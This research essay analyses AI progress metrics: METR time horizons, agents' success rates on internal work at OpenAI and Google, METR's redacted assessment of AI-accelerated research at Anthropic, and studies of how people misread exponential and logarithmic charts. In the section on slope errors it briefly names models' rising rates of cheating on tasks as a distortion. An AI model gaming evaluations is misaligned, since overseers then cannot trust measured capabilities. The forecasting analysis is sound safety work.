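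Time horizons can be very different outside software. METR found horizons in mathematics similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models see poorly. A METR researcher put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs, OpenAI found no relation between a job's price and a model's success, although price should be a fair guide to the hours required. The METR researcher still didn't know why. If task length doesn't predict success in a field, that field has no time horizon to extrapolate.

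### Success rates inside Google and OpenAI

Records of what agents do inside AI companies avoid some of these problems, because the tasks are real and experts set them. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses such records from November 2026 and earlier. It finds that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. OpenAI's own figure is lower, but Naam raised it to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. His benchmark-based horizons are roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long. The original AI 2027 scenario overshoots by more than a hundredfold.

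METR had warned that specialists might be up to ten times faster than its testers, which would leave a factor of three or four to explain. Naam says the gap arises because any benchmark that a program can grade favors clearly defined tasks. He concedes that exponential growth soon makes up for large gaps, since even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. If the gap at OpenAI stayed at 33-fold, AI performance on real work would trail benchmark results by about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest rate.

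His stronger claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% length grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend from June to October. The rise in unaided success that OpenAI reported between March and October looks like faster progress than that. Fitting METR's S-shaped curve to each month's success rates for the two bands of task length, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths, allows a rough comparison.

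| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| Implied length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 50% success, the length of real work that agents could do grew only somewhat more slowly than on METR's chart. At 80% it hardly grew, which fits Naam's account. The two rates differ because the October curve is flatter. Agents got much better at long tasks, while the curve implies little change on short ones. But 16 minutes is far outside the two-to-eight-hour range used for the calculation. If the curve were equally steep in both months, the lengths at 50% and 80% would both have doubled every three to four months, as on METR's chart. Naam's claim therefore depends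 on how agents do on short tasks, which these two bands don't directly measure.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise in success rates may come from changes in what researchers delegate. The effect could be large, because the success rates for monitoring a training run and for writing code that serves models to users are 54 percentage points apart. If researchers had moved a fifth of their requests from the harder kind to the easier, average success would have risen by 11 percentage points without any improvement in the model, about half the actual rise on the shorter tasks. They may equally have delegated harder work as the agents improved, in which case the figures understate progress.

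Success rates still vary by kind of work when tasks are grouped into broader categories. From August to October, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis and 43% of building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that between January and July, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

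OpenAI's benchmark scores can be compared with its records of real work over a similar period. The company's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 for Epoch AI's version, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). At five points per doubling, OpenAI's version doubles every 3.7 months. For real tasks at 50% success, the doubling time is three to five months depending on the curve, so progress on real work may have kept up with the benchmarks or lagged a little.

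The agents' value to researchers seems to have risen faster than their success rates. In an internal poll that Infobae describes, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. The poll is tiny and the respondents work for the company that makes the model, but it shows how an agent that fails half the time can still be worth having when somebody checks its work.

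Open-ended research remains the hardest case. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which researchers wrote down the main questions from two of their unpublished papers, and agents then had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer them. The researchers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them based on poor or synthetic data and left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach.

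Two papers from the same time measure the level of performance but not how fast it is changing. AI could therefore be improving much faster at checkable work than at other work without any chart showing it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave a similar caution about its estimate of Anthropic's progress, which relies on an index of easily checked tasks and may overstate the gain.

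### What an error in the slope costs

If every horizon on the chart is too long by the same factor k, each forecast date should be later by d × log₂ k, where d is the doubling time. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a tenfold error delays the date by a year and a 33-fold error delays it by 18 months, however distant the target. An error in the doubling time shifts the date more for more distant targets. A target ten doublings away is three years off at 3.6 months per doubling and more than five years off at 6.2 months, the value from the harsher version of Witkin's objection.

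Messy tasks, slow testers, missing context and the 50% bar mainly affect the curve's level, and a forecaster can allow for them with a correction of a year or two. Errors that vary with the length of the task or the age of the model can distort the slope. Examples are guessed lengths for the longest tasks, growing rates of cheating, and a difficulty curve that bends beyond a day. The January note for METR called the slope, then a doubling every six to seven months, and the resulting date of 2030 for month-long tasks the most important numbers in the 2025 paper. METR was right to stress the slope over any single point, and the slope has also changed the most. Horizons are now about a working week and doubling every 3.6 months, which moves the date for month-long tasks to mid-2027.

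The growth rate for real work at 80% success is still almost unknown, because the records cover only seven months at one company. Agents at OpenAI would need 4.9 doublings to go from 16-minute tasks to eight-hour ones. That would take until spring 2028 at METR's latest rate, or until 2034 at the 19-month doubling time implied by the flatter October curve.

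## Could the decisive change happen without showing on public curves?

Outsiders can't watch the work behind OpenAI's success rates or test AI companies' newest models. METR dates a model on its chart by when the developer announces it, but the developer can use the model for AI research as soon as training ends. Research inside a company could therefore speed up before any public curve moves. A public curve could also stay smooth through a decisive change if it doesn't measure the ability that matters, or if a small gain in ability has a large effect.

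### Models that the public charts leave out

Anthropic had at least three unreleased models in autumn 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and reports that Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July and Model 4 in September or October. By early November, Model 2 had gone more than three months without a public score, nearly one doubling time at METR's latest rate. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, says companies run their models on far more computing power than the public does, so the same model may achieve more inside the company than outside.

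If the delay between training and release stays the same, the public line has the right slope and is merely late. Each forecast then gives less notice by the length of the delay. If the delay grows, the slope is wrong too:

public growth rate = internal growth rate × (1 − g),

where g is how many months the delay lengthens with each month that passes. Suppose the delay grows from one month to seven over a year, so that g is one half. The public chart covers only six months of progress in that year, and an internal doubling time of 3.6 months looks like 7.2. People outside would think AI progress had slowed by half when nothing inside the company had changed.

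### What METR found inside Anthropic

The most detailed outside look at unreleased models so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for internal models, records of training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents, staff survey results, and about 15 interviews with key employees.

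METR had less access than an employee. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, Anthropic turned down a few requests for data, and METR called its supply of information "relatively narrow". Anthropic also had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still disclose that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on it.

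The main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 is its overall judgment about well-specified tasks. According to Infobae, the technical document for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7, and METR's 1.9 is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Without those models, the estimate would have missed about a fifth of the acceleration.

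METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. Across METR's whole range, that would mean AI alone makes progress 1.2 to 2.6 times as fast. But METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Anthropic's staff told METR that they use AI mainly as an assistant. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR cautions that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

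METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. La Nación's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also mentions disagreements within METR's team.

The estimate could be too high or too low. The AECI, like METR's own chart, leans towards tasks that are easy to check, so progress on messier work may have sped up less. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later speed-up. If the company's normal rate were 25% higher than the measured one, the factor of 1.9 would fall to about 1.5. On the other side, METR points to signs that some growth rates have recently risen further, and to times when the AECI grew more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

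### Spending, or a late start?

If the economists Garicano and Imas are right that each unit of AI progress takes more resources than the last, much of the acceleration would come from increased spending, and less from AI making research more productive. METR accepts part of this premise. It had thought a large acceleration would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on growing compute.

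METR's finding about training compute rules out only part of this reading, because a company can also spend more on experiments, staff, and running AI agents. METR saw figures for several of these, but outsiders did not. Spending on agents is especially hard to classify because it is both a resource and a measure of how much research AI is doing. The dispute matters for forecasts because progress that depends on ever larger budgets will slow when budget growth slows, but the acceleration can continue if AI is getting better at research for the same money.

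*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, gives a different explanation. The ECI frontier began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, but that speedup came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's showed no such change. Anthropic's models sped up by about the same amount in late 2025. If AI agents had doubled the frontier's pace a second time, it would now be rising four times as fast as it did originally, and it isn't. Instead, each company has had one doubling, and Anthropic's may simply be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later than OpenAI's.

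METR's remark about other causes in late 2025 partly supports this explanation, and no public evidence refutes it. Later models can also test it. If it is right, Anthropic's line should stay straight at its new slope, whereas a growing contribution from AI should make the line steepen again.

nostalgebraist and thezvi disagree about whether public scores alone reveal the break. nostalgebraist sees it in the ordinary ECI. thezvi thinks that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have seen a single step up at Claude Mythos and no change in the rate. The two are hard to tell apart at first, and they can happen together. When reasoning models arrived, Epoch AI found both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast.

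An industry-wide curve can steepen even when no company's growth has sped up. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Throughout that period, OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Total growth sped up because Anthropic became a larger part of the total. Similarly, a chart of the best model at each date steepens when a company that is improving faster overtakes the leader.

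### Surveys, code and controlled trials

Other measures of AI research acceleration vary far more widely than METR's. In informal polls on Anthropic's internal messaging system, staff who used the most capable internal model thought on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier. METR considers this very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and individual productivity gains are not the same as company-wide gains.

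Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) of METR tried to convert the figure into research output. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every model he tried implies that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with him, and no one else has checked his math.

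A large gain on part of a job produces a much smaller gain overall. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the whole job takes 56% as long, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Even instant coding would only double the pace. Reports of 12-fold gains and a measured doubling of progress can therefore both be roughly right.

A controlled trial would settle more, but useful AI makes trials harder to run. METR (2026) warned in February that its second trial, with 57 developers, may have lost the developers and tasks with the most to gain from AI. This bias already makes METR's estimate of the uplift too low, and it probably grows as AI improves.

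Chan and colleagues recommend tracking several measures together because each has different faults. These include how researchers divide their time, how a company divides its compute, and how much of its research budget goes to capital instead of staff. Any of these could change sharply while benchmark scores rose at their usual rate.

### What an outsider can check

| METR's finding | What outsiders can check | What they have to take on trust |
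|---|---|---|
| Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | Scores of released models, on the public ECI | Scores of Models 2, 3 and 4, until Anthropic releases them |
| Growth in training compute did not speed up | Rough estimates from chips and spending | Anthropic's own compute records |
| AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration | Whether the trend steepens again | Most of the evidence for the share |
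| No bottleneck is visible for 12 months | Whether progress holds up over that year | The analysis of the bottlenecks |

Most of these checks come months after the fact. If Anthropic releases Model 2 in a form close to the one METR saw, Epoch AI can score it, but by then the company will have newer models. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal.

Anthropic's own publications are not a full substitute. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR read the public and private versions of the company's August risk report and judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration". In May, METR (2026) had concluded that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey. Naam notes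 that Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that publishing what drives the acceleration would help rivals go faster and so increase the risks that worry METR. That is a serious reason, although he also says the secrecy protects the company commercially. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report sensitive measures confidentially to governments. Without some such arrangement, outsiders can't tell whether other companies have sped up in the same way.

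### How many models it takes to see a bend

If AI speeds up AI research, better AI arrives sooner and speeds up the research further. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that in some economic models this loop compresses many years of progress into months. Two quantities decide whether it gathers pace. Let s be the factor by which each doubling of the time horizon speeds up research, and r the factor by which the next doubling becomes harder. After n doublings, the doubling time is

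d × (r / s)ⁿ,

where d is the doubling time at the start. If s is larger than r, the line on a logarithmic chart curves upwards. If they are equal it stays straight, and if r is larger it flattens. In these terms, Garicano and Imas claim that r is well above one. That alone doesn't rule out a loop, because s could be larger still.

The start of a loop would look like a bend in the curve. For example, the doubling time might fall from four months to two while a new frontier model comes out every two months.

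| Months after the bend | New models | Growth on the old trend | Actual growth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.4× | 2× | 1.4 |
| 4 | 2 | 2× | 4× | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 2.8× | 8× | 2.8 |
| 8 | 4 | 4× | 16× | 4 |

METR's error bars have historically spanned a factor of about two in each direction. The first model after the bend is well inside that range, the second is at its edge, and the third is outside it. Fitting a line through all the new points works slightly better. With errors of that size, the change in slope should be about 2.2 standard errors after two models and 3.7 after three. Anything below about two could easily be chance. With an interval as wide as the one for Claude Opus 4.6, the change is only 2.0 standard errors after three models and 2.9 after four.

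Seeing the bend with reasonable confidence therefore takes three or four models, or six to eight months. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the analyst knows the old trend exactly and knows when the bend began. Real models also come from different companies at irregular intervals, and some are unusually good or bad.

The months spent recognising a bend in the trend use up much of the warning. Suppose the horizon is 40 hours when the bend begins, and the threshold that matters is a working year of 2,000 hours, which is 5.6 doublings away. Reaching it would take 23 months on the old trend but takes 11 after the bend. An analyst who recognises the bend after six months has five months left instead of the 17 expected on the old trend. If public models also trail internal ones by three months, about two remain.

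### Small gains, large effects

AI could also reach a decisive point while its abilities improve at a steady rate. If AI does a share a of the work almost instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole job goes 1 / (1 − a) times as fast. Suppose a starts at 50% and rises by five percentage points a month. Research goes from twice to four times its old speed in the first five months, and from 10 to 20 times in the ninth month alone. The work still done by people limits the overall speed, so automating the last of it has by far the largest effect. In practice, experiment time and the need for human review would limit the gain.

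The decisive change may come in work that AI can't yet do alone, such as the most important parts of training. KSL reports that Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" in this work. METR's chart and the AECI mostly cover well-specified tasks, so they could keep rising at their usual rate while AI acquired the ability to do this work alone.

An Anthropic index comes closer to measuring *a*. In September 2026 the company reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February, although people still supervised that work and Anthropic's own models did the rating. thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to full automation by the end of that year. The date depends on the shape of the curve. A straight line from 1% to 26% reaches 50% in February 2027, while an S-shaped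 curve through the same two points reaches it in October 2026.

Thompson, Mertens and their colleagues at MIT dispute that abilities themselves arrive suddenly. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) contrasts "crashing waves", in which AI goes from almost never to almost always succeeding at a task within a few years, with a "rising tide". It attributes the evidence for waves to METR. The team found steady improvement across thousands of tasks and concluded that waves are the exception.

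METR's formula can be used to estimate how fast a wave would be. At the steepness used in the earlier example (β of 1.06), the success rate on a task of fixed length takes about six doublings to rise from 10% to 90%, which is 21 months at METR's latest rate and three and a half years at the 2025 rate. In the wave picture, people who do week-long tasks would have under two years at the latest rate between AI's first successes and its near mastery, and their earlier warning would come from seeing AI master shorter tasks. In the tide picture, AI partly succeeds at their work long before it can do it reliably, so they get more notice from their own experience but no obvious moment to act.

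The MIT result is reassuring for most occupations, but less so for AI research, which is a small part of the economy and could easily be one of the exceptions. Steady improvement in an ability can also produce a sudden jump in results. The same summary mentions findings that AI fails at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. If such a project has 20 steps and every one must succeed, an AI with an 86% success rate per step completes only 5% of projects, while one with a 97% rate completes 54%. Counting finished projects would therefore show very little progress until near the end, even though measuring the steps could show the whole rise.

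## Do people notice danger in a gradual curve?

A chart of AI progress can warn people only if they read it correctly and see the change as large. Most of the evidence about how people read trend charts comes from coronavirus cases, climate records and invented series of numbers. AI trends move over months, specialists read them first, and the harm they might signal is in the future, so each finding applies only partly to AI.

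### How people continue an exponential series

In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue an exponentially growing series by intuition. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of the participants gave estimates below half the correct value, and two thirds gave estimates below a tenth of it. Researchers call this underestimation exponential growth bias.

Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, summarise the earlier results with a formula. If a series really grows by a factor of e^b at each step, people continue it as though the factor were

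α × e^(βb),

where α is about one and β is typically below 0.2. People therefore take account of less than a fifth of the growth rate. With β at 0.2, they expect a quantity that will grow 32-fold merely to double, since 32^0.2 = 2.

At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, a time horizon of 40 hours would grow to 1,280 hours, or nearly eight months of full-time work, in a year and a half. A reader with this bias would expect about 80 hours, or two weeks. The formula describes quick intuition, so it fits a newspaper reader's first impression better than a forecaster's estimate. More data points did not improve people's answers, so adding models to METR's chart probably won't correct the impression.

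*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* found that people show a much smaller bias with falling series, and about a quarter of the participants who worked with numbers extrapolated correctly. Someone could convert METR's figures into a falling series by counting how many horizon-length pieces make up a working year of 2,000 hours. At a 40-hour horizon there are 50 pieces, one doubling later there are 25, and after 5.6 doublings there is only one. But such a figure needs extra explanation, which might cancel the advantage.

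*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) tested whether misjudging exponential growth affects support for social distancing. It reports three online studies with Americans in the second half of March 2020, when US coronavirus cases were doubling every three days. In one, participants estimated the number of cases on each of the previous five days. Their estimates were too high for the early days and too low for the later ones, and on average they underestimated the growth by 46%.

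In another study, some participants first read a three-sentence note explaining that many people wrongly imagine steady growth and that cases were doubling every three days. Their estimates were less biased than the other participants', and they supported social distancing more strongly (P = 0.019, meaning a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if the note had no effect).

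In the remaining study, all participants saw the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days later. Fifteen days is five doublings, or a 32-fold rise. Some participants answered directly, while others first estimated the number at four points three days apart. Those who went step by step gave final estimates 173% higher and were more supportive of distancing and a lockdown (P = 0.024).

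This result is directly relevant to METR's chart, because everyone in the study knew the doubling time and many still failed to use it. Someone who hears that horizons double every 3.6 months may need to work through 80, 160, 320 and 640 hours to reach 1,280. The size of the effect on policy support is less clear. The article gives no figure for how much support rose, and neither P-value is very small.

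Earlier attempts to correct the bias had mostly failed. In *Exponential-growth bias and lifecycle consumption*, Levy and Tasoff (2016) paid a representative sample of Americans for correct answers and estimated that about a third were fully biased. A simple graphical aid did not help. Lammers and colleagues suggest that their own corrections worked because the virus mattered personally to participants and was prominent in the news. They also cite research suggesting that living through hyperinflation in Israel in the early 1980s made people more receptive to explanations of exponential growth.

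People get less experience of rapid doubling from AI than they did from the coronavirus. A week of coronavirus news in March 2020 covered more than two doublings, while the same growth in AI time horizons takes over eight months at METR's latest rate. The coronavirus numbers also measured the harm itself, so a participant who raised an estimate was picturing more sick people. A longer time horizon doesn't directly harm anyone. Someone who correctly expects a 1,280-hour horizon still has to decide what AI with that horizon would do to the world, and forecasters have a poor record on that question.

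The bias should matter less for specialists. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and found that mathematical knowledge reduced the underestimation, though it doesn't eliminate it, according to research reviewed by Lammers and colleagues. But AI forecasters calculate their dates instead of guessing them, and when Cotra and Greenblatt underestimated progress, it was mostly because they had assumed too long a doubling time. The bias probably does the most damage when forecasters present a trend to officials and the public.

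### Linear and logarithmic charts

AI horizons usually appear on a logarithmic scale, and during the pandemic several groups tested whether that choice misleads people about an epidemic.

Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, showed 2,074 US residents a graph of coronavirus deaths up to 18 April 2020. About half saw it on a linear scale and the rest on a logarithmic one. Participants said whether deaths had risen more between 31 March and 6 April or between 6 and 12 April. They also answered a similar question about an invented infection and forecast the number of deaths a week ahead. The researchers compared each forecast with the range from a standard statistical model. The percentages below are calculated from their regression results before adjusting for differences between participants.

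| Result | Linear graph | Logarithmic graph |
|---|---|---|
| Compared the two periods correctly | 84% | 41% |
| Compared periods correctly for the invented infection | 92% | 10% |
| Forecast fell inside the model's 95% range | 41% | 30% |
| Forecast fell outside the model's 99% range | 53% | 64% |

The differences in understanding are very large, but the question suits a linear graph because it asks how many deaths each period added, which such a graph shows as the height of the rise. A logarithmic graph shows how many times larger the total became. By April that ratio was shrinking, so the later period looked like the smaller rise.

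Someone following AI often needs to know the ratio by which capabilities are growing. If METR's doubling time fell from four months to two, the line on a logarithmic chart would bend upwards. On a linear chart, both rates produce a curve that rises steeply, and few people could tell them apart by eye.

Logarithmic graphs also seem to help with forecasting when growth is exponential, because the reader only has to extend a straight line. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 participants came close to the right values with logarithmic graphs and fell far short with linear ones. An experiment with Lithuanian participants, *Is my visualization better than yours?*, found neither scale better overall, since people underestimated growth on the linear graph and overestimated it on the logarithmic one. Romano's logarithmic group also forecast higher numbers than the linear group,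 but their graph was already flattening. METR's series has stayed close to a straight line or bent upwards, so the study with 122 participants is probably the better guide for AI.

Ryan and Evers, in *Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment*, found that people who saw COVID-19 data on a logarithmic graph rather than a linear one considered the virus less dangerous, supported policies against it less, and were less inclined to take precautions. Education reduced these effects but did not eliminate them.

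Romano and colleagues also report effects on attitudes, but these are fragile. In the simple comparison between the groups, people who saw the linear graph were slightly more worried about the health crisis (p = 0.081) and wanted non-essential businesses to stay closed about two days longer, a gap that could easily be chance. That gap grows to about 15 to 17 days once the researchers adjust for other answers. Participants gave some of those answers, such as how well they understood the graph, after seeing it. Because the graph affected these answers, adjusting for them can create differences between the groups that random assignment would otherwise rule out. Even the adjusted results are mixed, since the linear group wanted closures to last longer but was less supportive of closing businesses at all.

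Romano and colleagues guess that the flattening curve made people shown the logarithmic graph think the worst was nearly over. If so, the effect depends on the curve flattening, and a straight-line trend in AI progress would not produce it.

Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020) interviewed 2,500 Canadians between 3 and 5 April 2020 for *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*. One group saw a linear graph of cases, another saw a logarithmic graph, and a control group saw no graph. All three groups gave essentially the same answers about how strongly they supported the instruction to stay at home and when they expected people to return to work.

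Neither graph, therefore, changed opinion more than showing no graph did. But 54% of respondents already gave the highest possible score for support, so the graphs had limited room to raise it. The researchers suggest that Canadians had already made up their minds or had already seen many graphs of both kinds. Neither explanation would apply to people seeing METR's chart for the first time, so the study is better evidence about the middle of a crisis than about the start of one.

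A linear version of METR's chart would look more alarming, but it would show the same apparent explosion at its right-hand edge every year, so it couldn't show when to act. If the top of a chart ten centimetres high stood for 17 hours, METR's estimate for the best model of April 2026, then GPT-4, with its horizon of 3.5 minutes, would sit a third of a millimetre above the bottom. GPT-5 would be at about two centimetres. An exponential curve on a linear chart always looks like this, whether the chart ends in 2023 or in 2026, because the last doubling fills the top half and the last three fill seven eighths.

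For AI, a logarithmic chart is better for forecasting, but a linear chart probably gives the public a better sense of how many hours the latest models have gained. There is only weak evidence that changing the scale would change what people want done.

### How quickly the unusual becomes normal

People who read the numbers correctly may still stop finding them remarkable. In 1995 Daniel Pauly described "shifting baselines" among his fellow fisheries scientists, with each generation taking the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal.

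Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, measured how fast people's sense of normal weather changes. They used 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they counted the posts about weather and compared the temperature with the average for the same week in 1981 to 1990. People posted more about weather when cold weather was colder than usual, or when hot, humid weather was hotter than usual.

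People posted less about unusual temperatures as those temperatures recurred. After more than five years of the same unusual cold, they no longer commented on it more than on ordinary weather. The pattern suggests that people judge the weather against what they experienced two to eight years earlier, giving the most weight to years two to four. Comments on heat declined faster, but that estimate is less precise and depends on looking only at humid places.

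People might have stopped posting about extreme temperatures because they had adapted to them. To check, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures were still associated with a more negative mood after five to ten years, long after people had stopped remarking on them. People's silence was therefore poor evidence that they had adapted.

The researchers then applied this shifting baseline to climate projections for the rest of the century under a high-emissions scenario. The projected warming is very large relative to 1981 to 2010 but only slightly above zero relative to the shifting baseline, and in 26% of years the weather is cooler than people would by then expect.

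The same thing can happen with an exponential trend. If people compare today's AI with the AI of a time L ago, and the quantity doubles every d, the change they perceive is

2^(L/d).

Steady exponential growth never becomes more surprising, because how large it feels doesn't depend on how long it has lasted. It feels larger only if the doubling time is shorter or the observer's memory is longer.

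How fast AI seems to improve depends largely on L, the age of the baseline people compare it with. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about 100,000-fold over the five-year baseline from the weather study, which would be hard to miss. The growth is tenfold compared with the best model of a year ago, but only 36% compared with a record set seven weeks ago, which is roughly how long the median record-holder has kept its lead.

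We can't tell from the weather study which baseline people use for AI. Any particular week comes once a year, so five years includes about five encounters with unusual weather in that week. If people adapt according to the number of encounters instead of the time elapsed, they could get used to AI much faster. Five new AI records take about eight months, and horizons grow less than fivefold in that time.

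Posts also measure only what people talk about, not whether they believe the climate is changing or what policy they support. Moore and colleagues cite research suggesting that policy tends to advance while the public is paying attention to a problem, so a loss of attention would still matter. An AI chart might lose attention even more easily, because bad weather keeps making people uncomfortable after they stop mentioning it, while a longer time horizon causes no daily discomfort.

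A chart can partly correct for readers' shifting expectations by keeping the old values in view. METR's chart shows the two-second tasks of 2019 alongside the latest model's results. This helps specialists who look at the whole series, but it does little for people who hear about models one at a time, each compared with the one before.

### The lake that stopped freezing

The experiments closest to this question are in *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*. Liu, Snell and colleagues tested whether people take the same warming more seriously when it is shown as a record of whether a lake froze each winter than when it is shown as a slowly rising temperature.

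The researchers recruited 799 Americans online and kept 766 after excluding people who failed an attention check or barely looked at the graph. Participants read about Townsville, an invented town where people skate on the lake in winter. Each saw one graph covering 1939 to 2019, showing either the average winter temperature or whether the lake froze each year. The researchers matched the graphs in pairs so that the trend was equally strong in both formats.

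Participants rated how much climate change had affected the town on a scale from 1 to 10. The average rating was 7.5 among people who saw the freezing record and 6.6 among people who saw the temperatures. People who saw only the freezing record also gave a higher average rating for how much the temperature had changed (7.3, compared with 6.6 among people who saw the temperatures).

*Perceived impact of climate change* (2025), an abstract from the foundation that funded the work, reports a Cohen's d of 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. At 0.40, a randomly chosen person from the freezing group would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the format made no difference.

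The effect held up in a replication with 440 people and in a further experiment with 301. In the further experiment, the temperature graph had a trend line drawn through it, which rules out the explanation that people had failed to see the temperature rising. Another 247 people saw real records from five lakes that are losing their ice. Their average ratings were 7.8 for freezing and 6.7 for temperature.

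Liu and colleagues think that people see a sudden break in the yes-or-no freezing record. In a separate experiment with 398 people, 73% of those who saw the freezing record reported a point where the pattern changed, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. The first group also agreed more closely on the year of the change. People who saw a break rated the impact of climate change at 7.65 on average, compared with 6.7 for those who didn't or weren't sure.

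The graphs contained no real breaks, because the researchers had generated every one with a constant rate of change. They then wrote a statistical model that detects breaks as well as the data allow, and it found the same false breaks. With temperatures, the model can attribute part of a slow rise to ordinary variation between years. A yes-or-no record of freezing leaves less room for that, so a gradual drift from mostly frozen to mostly unfrozen looks like a switch.

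Part of the effect may come from emotion, since people may find a lake without skating sadder than a number. To test this with 200 more people, the researchers relabelled the freezing record as winters above or below 29°F. Describing winters by whether the lake froze made some difference when the trend was unclear, but little when it was clear.

The journal version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), presents the format as a way to improve communication without giving up accuracy. The individual data points are accurate, but the format works partly by giving people a false impression of when the change happened. That is a drawback for a trend like METR's, where one of the main questions is whether progress has suddenly sped up.

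People who saw the temperature graph still rated the impact at 6.6 out of 10, well above the middle of the scale. Some of that probably reflects what they already believed about climate change, since every graph showed some warming and the experiment had no flat one for comparison. But the rating suggests that people do notice a gradual curve when they look at it, and that a yes-or-no record moderately increases the impact they perceive.

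AI progress can also be shown as a yes-or-no record, like whether a lake froze each winter. METR estimated that the best model succeeded at eight-hour tasks less than half the time in late 2025 and at least half the time by February 2026. The lake froze in some winters and not in others for decades, whereas this record changes once and stays changed. But the date of the change depends on the task length chosen. At one hour it came during 2025, while at 40 hours it may not have come even by November 2026, when Todd estimated that the best available models had reached 30 to 40 hours. METR's confidence interval for the February model was so wide that even the eight-hour crossing was uncertain at the time. Choosing the length in advance and tying an action to it is a matter for policy.

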